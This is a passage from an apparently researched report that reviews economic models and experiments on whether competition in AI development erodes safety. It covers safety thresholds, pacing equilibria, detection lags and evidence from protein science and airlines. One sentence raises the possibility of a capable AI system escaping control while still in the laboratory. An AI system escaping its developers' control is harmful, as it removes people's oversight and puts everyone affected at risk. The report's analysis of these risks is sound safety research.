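Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. In the model, a state's behaviour depends on how decisive it believes the race is, so exaggerated claims that a breakthrough is near and certain could increase the danger. So could a small lead if both governments think it will settle the contest.

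### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how more safety research can backfire, even though it lowers the chance that any given system fails. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period they choose whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is safer but less likely to win.

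Stafford and colleagues work through an example in which one state starts ahead and enmity is fairly low, with losing 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. The outcome depends on the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys its most powerful version. Above about 20 per cent, both states hold back at first, and they use a safer version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys a safer version while the laggard waits. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. Research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore start a race that both states had been avoiding and raise the overall risk of disaster.

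Once both states deploy everything they have, further safety improvements lower the overall risk. Large improvements can therefore help where small ones do harm. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. The thresholds at which improvements start to help depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and the authors assume that where several equilibria exist, the states reach the least dangerous one. They suggest fully autonomous weapons as a possible real-world example. Major powers have held back from fielding them partly because they fear terrible mistakes, and modest safety gains might persuade governments that the weapons are good enough to use.

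The model also suggests that a race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are close. A laggard with no real chance of winning gives up. But one that dislikes its rival enough, and whose technology could win with some luck, may deploy early because it has little other hope. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more careful. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the runner-up knows exactly what cutting safety would achieve, and gives up when the leader has left it nothing to gain.

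The paper warns against concluding that other countries should help the laggard, since reducing enmity may work better. In its model, greater enmity never lowers the risk. The effects of a safety exchange between the United States and China could therefore depend on how hostile the two countries are at the time.

### The number of competitors

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in the Armstrong example from 67 to 83 per cent when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind the leader. More teams also raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

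Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

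Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can all help in some circumstances. But a merged firm may have more resources, and more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They raise the risk on one side of the critical number and lower it on the other, so a government can't assume that a single well-funded national champion would be safer. The champion would still face its foreign rival.

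### One winner, one finish line and a price for safety

All these results rest on assumptions that may not fit AI. One is that a single winner takes the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies what happens in the Armstrong model if firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps less. Suppose two firms with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 each pledge half the prize to causes they care about, and value a donated dollar at 60 cents. Effective enmity falls to 0.625, and if both firms know all capabilities, the risk falls from 67 to about 49 per cent.

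This pledge works only if every firm joins and the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm made powerful by its AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Such a pledge would be even harder for two states, because no court could enforce it and military power is difficult to donate.

Rivals may also cut safety because the loser of a race can cause a disaster too. In the Armstrong model only the winner's AI can do so, but real developers test and deploy systems whether or not they end up in front. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states' precautions affect the risk, safety gets worse. Caution still slows a state down just as much, but now removes only part of the danger. If losing is as bad as disaster, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and both states' precautions count equally, each state chooses half the safety it would have chosen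 if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless that level would have been very high.

If AI development is a race with a finish line, a small lead at the right moment is extremely valuable. If it is instead an endless contest to stay ahead, Askell and colleagues expect companies to feel the most pressure to hurry when they are close together. They cite research suggesting that endless races tend to produce one entrenched leader, which has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

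Rivals may not benefit from being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can push firms to deploy too early when the first mover has an advantage, particularly if their technologies are similar. Competition can also make firms wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments.

In the Armstrong score, precautions always slow a team down. But some safety work has the opposite effect, because reliable systems are easier to sell than erratic ones, and developers would do that work even if they had no concern about disasters. Askell and colleagues need only assume that safety spending adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. Competition can therefore still lead developers to skip the most expensive precautions, such as delaying a release for a long time or abandoning a profitable system.

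How much this matters depends on μ, the range of capability divided by the capability a team gives up for full safety. Nobody has measured μ for AI. Two teams with no information and *e* = 1 choose full safety once μ reaches 2. Reducing what teams give up for safety would have the same effect as raising μ, so research that does this could weaken the race even if rivals trusted each other no more than before.

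The Armstrong model also lets each team choose only once, so it leaves out rivals who watch and respond to each other over time. Laboratory experiments can test whether people cut safety as the formulas predict.

### When cooperation becomes rational

The payoff tables given earlier for the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are special cases of a condition that Askell and colleagues set out for two companies. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. It gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. Being careful is rational when

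*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is the same as *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). The left side is what the company gains from care when its rival is careful, and the right side is what it loses from care when its rival is careless, each weighted by how likely it is. No amount of trust is enough if *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The rival has its own payoffs and its own estimate, so the condition has to hold for both companies.

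In the Armstrong race, the condition explains why large and small cuts pose different problems. With two uninformed teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team that stays fully safe against a fully safe rival has an expected payoff of 0.5. Cutting its safety level to 0.82 raises that to 0.54, but cutting it to 0.5 lowers it to 0.44. If the teams could choose only full or half safety, they would be in an assurance game, and each would choose full safety if it thought the rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The race to the bottom happens because they can also make small cuts, each of which benefits the team at the time it makes it, so a promise not to abandon safety altogether would do little to stop the race.

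Askell and colleagues recommend that developers correct mistaken beliefs about risks and about each other's interests, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward firms that keep to high standards. Several of these steps raise *p*. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Companies can cooperate and still compete, as long as they keep up an agreed level of safety.

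In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. If rivals believed it, such a promise would reduce the number of competitors and the enmity between them. But it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify, and competition could easily distort that judgement.

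Askell and colleagues also compare two American schemes for industry self-regulation, one in nuclear power and one in chemicals. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can punish operators that ignore the scheme. No regulator could punish the United States or China in the same way.

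## When would rivals hold back without being forced to?

Unlike the teams in the Armstrong model, real companies watch each other and can change speed, so if one slows down, its rival may too, even without a regulator. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two firms that care only about profit would do this.

### Racing and pacing

In the model, each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, they share a hazard, a yearly rate λ of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard continues during a pause,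 because existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up with them. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

A firm's profit is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's capability, and α is larger than β. Its profit grows at rate α if it races alone, shrinks at rate β if only its rival races, and grows at rate α − β if both race. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

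Suppose both firms start level at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. If they race forever, each expects future profits worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

times its current yearly profit. If they pace forever, their profits grow more slowly but they face no hazard, so the value is

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

With *r* = 0.06, α − β = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 25. Racing is worth 33.3 at a hazard of 1 per cent a year and 20 at 3 per cent. Pacing and racing are worth the same at a hazard of 2 per cent, which is also the yearly profit growth each firm gives up when both pace.

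This comparison alone does not make pacing an equilibrium, because neither firm can bring about joint pacing by itself. Each needs a reason to expect its rival to pace, and a reason not to race ahead while the rival does. In the model, a threat can supply both reasons. The firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. If each firm sees the other's moves immediately, this threat is enough whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. If joint pacing is worth less, no threat can sustain it permanently, because a firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing however its rival responds.

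Racing can sustain itself too. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α a year, more than the (1 − *g*)(α − β) it would give up if both slowed. In return, it avoids the hazard only until the rival passes it. So there are two cutoffs and three regions. In the example column, α is 0.08 and β is 0.04.

| Hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
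|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 2% to 4% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 4% a year | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

If the hazard rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, the same conditions apply to an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

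In the middle region the firms are in something like the assurance game. At 3 per cent they could be stuck in a race worth 20 to each of them, even though pacing would be worth 25. A leader can try to escape by slowing down and waiting for its rival, but it loses some profit if the rival keeps racing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead tries this, gets no response and goes back to racing, losing about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits. The loss can therefore be small, but a firm that is sure its rival won't respond still won't slow down.

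Restraint also has to begin early. Suppose both firms are already above the threshold and the hazard is 3 per cent. They can pause, but they still face the hazard and forgo growth until safety research catches up. With the numbers above, they prefer pausing only if the wait is shorter than about five years. If it is longer, both would rather keep racing, even though they would have chosen to pace had they started at the threshold.

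Safety improvements can discourage or encourage pacing, depending on the kind. If making dangerous systems less likely to fail lowers the hazard from 3 to 1 per cent, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Two firms that had been pacing with no risk would start a race with roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster in its first decade. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their model. Faster progress towards systems that are safe to build favours pacing, because the firms give up less growth by waiting. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall from 2 and 4 per cent to 1 and 2 per cent, and pacing is the only equilibrium at a hazard of 3 per cent.

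The cutoffs also rise in proportion to the growth that racing brings. If α and β were both ten times as large, pacing would be possible only if the hazard were at least 20 per cent a year. That is discouraging for an industry that expects very fast growth. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they also cared about the harm to society.

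### Slow news and distrust

The threat that sustains pacing works only if firms find out what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* studies what happens when they find out late. Each firm in this earlier model develops at full speed until it stops, and can't restart. The hazard exists only while the more advanced firm is still developing, so it ends once both have stopped.

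If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the hazard outweighs what a firm would gain by going on alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If the news is delayed, the rival pulls further ahead and the danger continues until the news arrives. If news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms could still agree to stop together.

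In the paper's example, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 per cent. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 years, but such an extreme hazard makes firms unusually willing to stop. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer the other to stop first. How far they go past the safe stopping point depends on the delay, and approaches zero as the delay does.

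Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms can then try agreeing to stop on the same day, or one can stop first and hope the other follows.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival learns of the stop sooner and stops too. But it can ruin an agreement to stop on the same day, because neither firm stops if both wait to confirm that the other has. Each firm is tempted to wait, and with fast detection it loses little by doing so if its rival keeps the agreement.

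With the same numbers, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is a little longer than 28 months, stopping together can be an equilibrium. If it is between about 28 and 7 months, neither firm stops in any equilibrium. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise never stop first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end the firms' restraint, though a large improvement would restore it.

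This problem arises only when trust is low, but how low depends heavily on the hazard. In the example, where the hazard is 1 a year, the problem disappears once each firm thinks its rival is more than about 12 per cent likely to be rational. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, that threshold rises to about 42 per cent under the paper's formulas. Neither figure is a forecast for AI companies. Besides providing for inspections, an agreement may need to specify who stops first or give each side another reason not to wait.

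### Progress behind closed doors

Companies often have more capable AI models in their laboratories than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their later model by assuming that an AI model becomes visible and starts to earn profits and create risk only after a lag of *L* years. A firm can then race in secret for *L* years while its rival paces. By the time the rival finds out, the cheating firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

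Whether this temptation destroys pacing depends on how much the firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. With the earlier numbers, the paper's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to nearly 16 years at a hazard of 3 per cent, but only about 15 months at 2.1 per cent, just above the lower cutoff of 2 per cent. Below that cutoff, pacing can't survive even with no lag, while above the upper cutoff of 4 per cent it can survive any lag.

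Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. The paper suggests an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Shorter detection lags never make pacing harder in this model, because a firm already expects its rival to pace and news of cheating triggers a race. In the earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can make stopping harder, because a firm doubts whether its rival will ever stop and uses the news to delay its own decision.

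The later model probably understates the value of openness, because in it a hidden system does no harm until it is deployed. A capable system could be stolen or escape control while still in the laboratory, so an evaluator might prevent an accident as well as deter cheating.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Firms race partly because they want to beat each other and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons. Gan models three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

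A disaster at any lab destroys the future value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to win it by arriving earlier. With Gan's numbers, a lab that arrives a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, instead of one third.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, so each additional month of delay usually reduces the total hazard. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is large enough to outweigh what the month costs it. Gan writes this minimum as

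*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly the contest rewards a head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to 0.0825. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 comes from the hazard externality, meaning that each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest. A common rule that set one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint value would require a reduction of only 0.0025, because the labs together bear the whole hazard and one of them wins the prize whatever the pace.

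| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 91 per cent of that reduction, and removing the hazard externality then achieves the other 9. If the externality is removed first, it accounts for 61 per cent and the contest for 39. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction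 and the externality for 35.

These proportions change when the technology is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 69 per cent when Gan removes it first, 20 per cent when Gan removes it second, and 44 per cent on average. The externality explains slightly more than half. A policy that only made the prize less attractive would leave part of the problem in place.

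One lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. When one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the one the common rule achieves.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six American companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from a head start. It could lower the risk by making the labs work harder on safety, but they would offset part of that gain by going faster. If the share of computing power used for safety rises from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs raise their capability share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe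 falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

The model also has the unexpected result that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

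The inputs are scenario judgments, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that split. The contest therefore accounts for whatever impatience and the externality don't, so its large share partly results from how Gan built the example.

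The calibration also fails for some plausible inputs. If the takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the assumed 50 per cent share an equilibrium. The labs still race in such cases. With the original contest strength and a 12-month takeoff, they spend 95 per cent of their computing power on capability, the most the model allows. The calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because impatience and the externality alone then push the labs beyond 50 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. The surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the risk in Gan's scenario should be higher, but a reader who still puts it at 10 per cent can't use the split between contest and externality.

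Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint than Fudenberg and Koh, largely because each lab in Gan's model fixes its research share at the start. A lab therefore cannot slow down on condition that the others do, or speed up to punish one that cheats. Real companies can do both, though imperfectly, so Gan's result is a better guide to a one-sided pledge than to a reciprocal one.

### From firms to states

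Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but leave the extension to others. Some of their reasoning applies to states with little change. Two governments can face the same disaster, watch each other and respond to what they see. A state also has much more to lose in a disaster than a company's profits, so it should be willing to hold back at a lower level of risk.

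States may care more than firms about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, and the paper concludes that rivals cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for disaster. The paper treats defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one, so its conclusion depends on governments seeing them that way.

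The pacing model gives a less bleak result when states have the same concern for relative position. A state that cares mainly about relative position has a β almost as large as its α. If β rises from 0.04 to 0.07 while α stays at 0.08, the hazard needed for pacing falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent. This is because neither state gains much on the other when both advance equally, so they give up little by slowing down together. But racing can still sustain itself at any hazard below 4 per cent. Strong rivalry therefore widens the range of hazards in which both racing and pacing are possible, which makes each state's expectations of the other matter more.

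This holds only if a lead brings a continuing advantage and not a final victory. In the pacing model, both firms keep earning profits however far one falls behind, but a government may fear that a rival with a large lead would dominate it permanently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models states with this fear and allows one to start ahead. In one case both race, in another both pause, and in a third either can happen, depending on trust. In a fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The follower in the pacing model also races while the leader waits, but it matches the leader's pace once it catches up. A laggard that wants to win would keep racing after catching up, and a leader that expects this has less reason to wait.

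Prestige could have a similar effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on the space race that treats prestige as one reason states compete and suggests a parallel with the United States and China. Much of the prestige goes to whoever is first, so a government that wants it may not be content with a tie.

A national law could impose Gan's common rule on every American lab and remove much of the competition between them. But internationally, the United States would be restraining itself alone, like a single lab that slows down while its rivals carry on. The 27 per cent figure doesn't apply to competition between countries, because it comes from a model of three equal companies competing for a commercial prize. Chinese developers might respond more or less than the rivals in the model, depending on whether they saw the law as a chance to slow down or to catch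 up.

The results on distrust probably matter more for states than for firms. A company has to release a product to earn money from it, which reveals some of what the product can do, whereas a government can use a system in secret for years. Governments also more readily believe that a foreign adversary would never stop than that a local company wouldn't. If two rival governments believe this about each other, each will want proof before it slows down, and they could keep racing while they wait for it, even if both would honour an agreement.

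## Does competition lower safety in experiments and in other fields?

Formal models describe what competitors would do if they understood their payoffs and acted on them. Real people may be more or less careful than these models predict. Researchers have tested this in experiments, and fields such as protein science and spaceflight have a longer record of competition than AI.

### A race played in rounds

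The main experiment on AI races is based on a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In each round, every player develops its technology safely or unsafely. A safe player pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe player pays nothing and advances at a higher speed *s*. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*. A player who is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one who is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Unlike teams in the Armstrong model, players can respond to each other, and some start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

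If the race is short and the prize is large, the small benefits hardly matter. Suppose a safe player needs *W* rounds to finish. If both players are always safe, they share the prize, and each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. If both are always unsafe, they finish sooner but may lose everything, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/(2*W*). Both are therefore better off safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

An unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize. It earns *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/*W* per round and leaves its rival almost nothing. In the model, players tend to copy whoever is doing well, and safe play is favoured if it earns more on average when half the opponents are safe and half unsafe. That requires

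*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, all the players would be better off if everyone played safe, but unsafe play takes over. In this range, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent and an assurance game above it, although players in the assurance game still tend to end up in the bad equilibrium. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues think regulation could do more harm than good. That advice is based on the racers' own gains and losses, so it is a poor guide to a technology that can hurt outsiders.

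### What people did in the game

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published a test of the game with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant represented a company and played against one other person. Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

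After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

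The rules imply these expected payoffs in a race of nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two players who are always Unsafe do slightly better than two who are always Safe, so this is not a race to the bottom. At 60 and 90 per cent, constant Unsafe play is ruinous for both, but a single Unsafe move against a careful rival still greatly benefits the player who makes it. Small cuts to safety are tempting here for the same reason as in the Armstrong model.

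Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance their predictions that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that choices in a separate gambling task would predict who played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their taste for gambles did not clearly predict how they played.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference. But 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group, and the three groups played on different dates. The lower risk may therefore not be the only reason the 10 per cent group behaved differently.

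Fernández Domingos and Han based the paper's main claims on patterns they looked for after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analyses, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80 to 90 per cent for a player who had just played Safe. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the odds rose by about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

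The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead played Unsafe more often. The rules also gave a player who was behind a special reason to be careless. Unsafe moves paid more in every round, and a loser could not suffer a setback, whereas a country that is behind in AI can still be harmed by its own accidents.

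The players in each pair also shared a history, so an Unsafe reply may reflect something other than the opponent's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these patterns as causal. They also simulate a population whose members follow four simple strategies, and the simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the groups. But they chose some of its settings to fit the data, so the match adds little independent support.

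A larger problem is that the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every participant had a rival. People developing the technology alone might also have chosen Unsafe for the higher payment in each round, and the experiment didn't include a group of them for comparison.

Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex ran a simpler experiment in 2019 that did include this comparison. Participants gathered evidence to solve small puzzles, and could answer early or wait and collect more. Some earned money for every correct answer, while others could lose the reward if a competitor answered first. Those with a competitor gathered less evidence and made more mistakes. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, which makes the result firmer evidence than the patterns in the AI race game, although wrong answers to the puzzles harmed nobody.

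*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the AI race game with seven language models. The models had no common strategy, and adding competitors did not consistently make them more or less careful. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected payoffs. Relabeling the two choices could also change what they did. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people or governments would behave, or even of how the same models would act in a real contest.

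### Rushed science

Scientists who fear that another team will publish first also have to choose between speed and care. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, leave an unusually good record of this choice. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard scores for how detailed each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures from this archive, each the first for its protein.

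Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if two teams had been working on it at the same time, which was true of about 8 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories. But a team decides how much to hurry before it knows whether it has a rival, so they also needed to estimate how much competition each team would have expected. They assumed that the most promising proteins attract the most rivals, and measured promise by predicting how often other scientists would cite each structure. The predictions used only facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

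Teams working on promising proteins, those at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than teams working on proteins at the 10th. They finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. Hill and Stein find the same pattern when they compare projects by the same lead scientist, so it doesn't arise just because careless scientists choose promising proteins.

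The quality gap might exist because promising proteins have structures that are harder to work out. Adjusting for molecule size shrinks the gap by only about 10 per cent, but size may not capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compare ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which public funders pay to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other teams, so they have less reason to fear that a rival will publish first.

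For the least promising proteins, ordinary laboratories and genomics groups produced work of similar quality. Quality fell as proteins became more promising, but much more steeply in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the extra fall to competition. They estimate that, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of promise, competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and sped up the work by more than four months. This is a stronger test than the simple comparison, because hidden difficulties should affect both kinds of team. But it assumes that they affect both equally, and the genomics groups tended to work on smaller and simpler proteins.

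In a more direct comparison, structures that were in a race took about five months less than the others but were almost the same quality. Hill and Stein explain that the races they can observe are a poor measure of the competition scientists expected. They therefore compare work on human proteins with work on other proteins, because human proteins attract more rivals, probably due to their medical uses. Work on human proteins was 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein estimate that the added competition made it two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations worse. This estimate is valid only if competition is the sole reason that work on human proteins differs in quality, which nobody can prove.

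Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some at random that a rival team was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. The 309 who answered expected the project to take 17 months if a rival was very unlikely and 11 if one was very likely. Those told to expect a rival also said they would do slightly fewer checks. Their overall score was 3.4 per cent lower, with drops of 5 to 10 per cent for the most important checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. However, the project was imagined, and only roughly one in ten of those asked replied. Scientists may also not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger.

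The penalty for losing a race in science is mild. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, though winners received more attention. If that is enough to make scientists hurry, a government that fears domination might hurry much more. The harm from rushed science is also easier to repair than an AI disaster might be. Later teams eventually redid most of the poor structures, and Hill and Stein put the cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

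### Airlines and hospitals

Until 1978 the US government controlled air fares and routes, so airlines competed mainly on service. A review by the economist Rose describes a widespread fear that deregulation would push airlines to save money on qualities that passengers can't easily see, including safety. The fear proved largely wrong. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year to 3.8, and passenger deaths from about 168 a year to 122. Flying had been getting safer for decades, so the fall can't be credited to competition, but it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in standards.

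The record of individual airlines is less reassuring. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines. Competition could therefore reduce safety by reducing profits. But the study did not measure competition, and bad management could cause both low profits and accidents. For the industry as a whole, profits show no clear link with accidents over roughly the same period.

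Deregulation let airlines choose their fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration kept setting safety rules and inspecting airlines. Airlines therefore competed more, but none could openly fall below the legal minimum for safety. Rose (1992), in *Fear of Flying?*, suggests that intense public and press attention may be the ultimate reason flying kept getting safer. But passengers do not appear to reward the safest airline. Savage, a transport economist, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it may be the quality that matters most. He blames market failures, which leave mainstream airlines with similar levels of safety.

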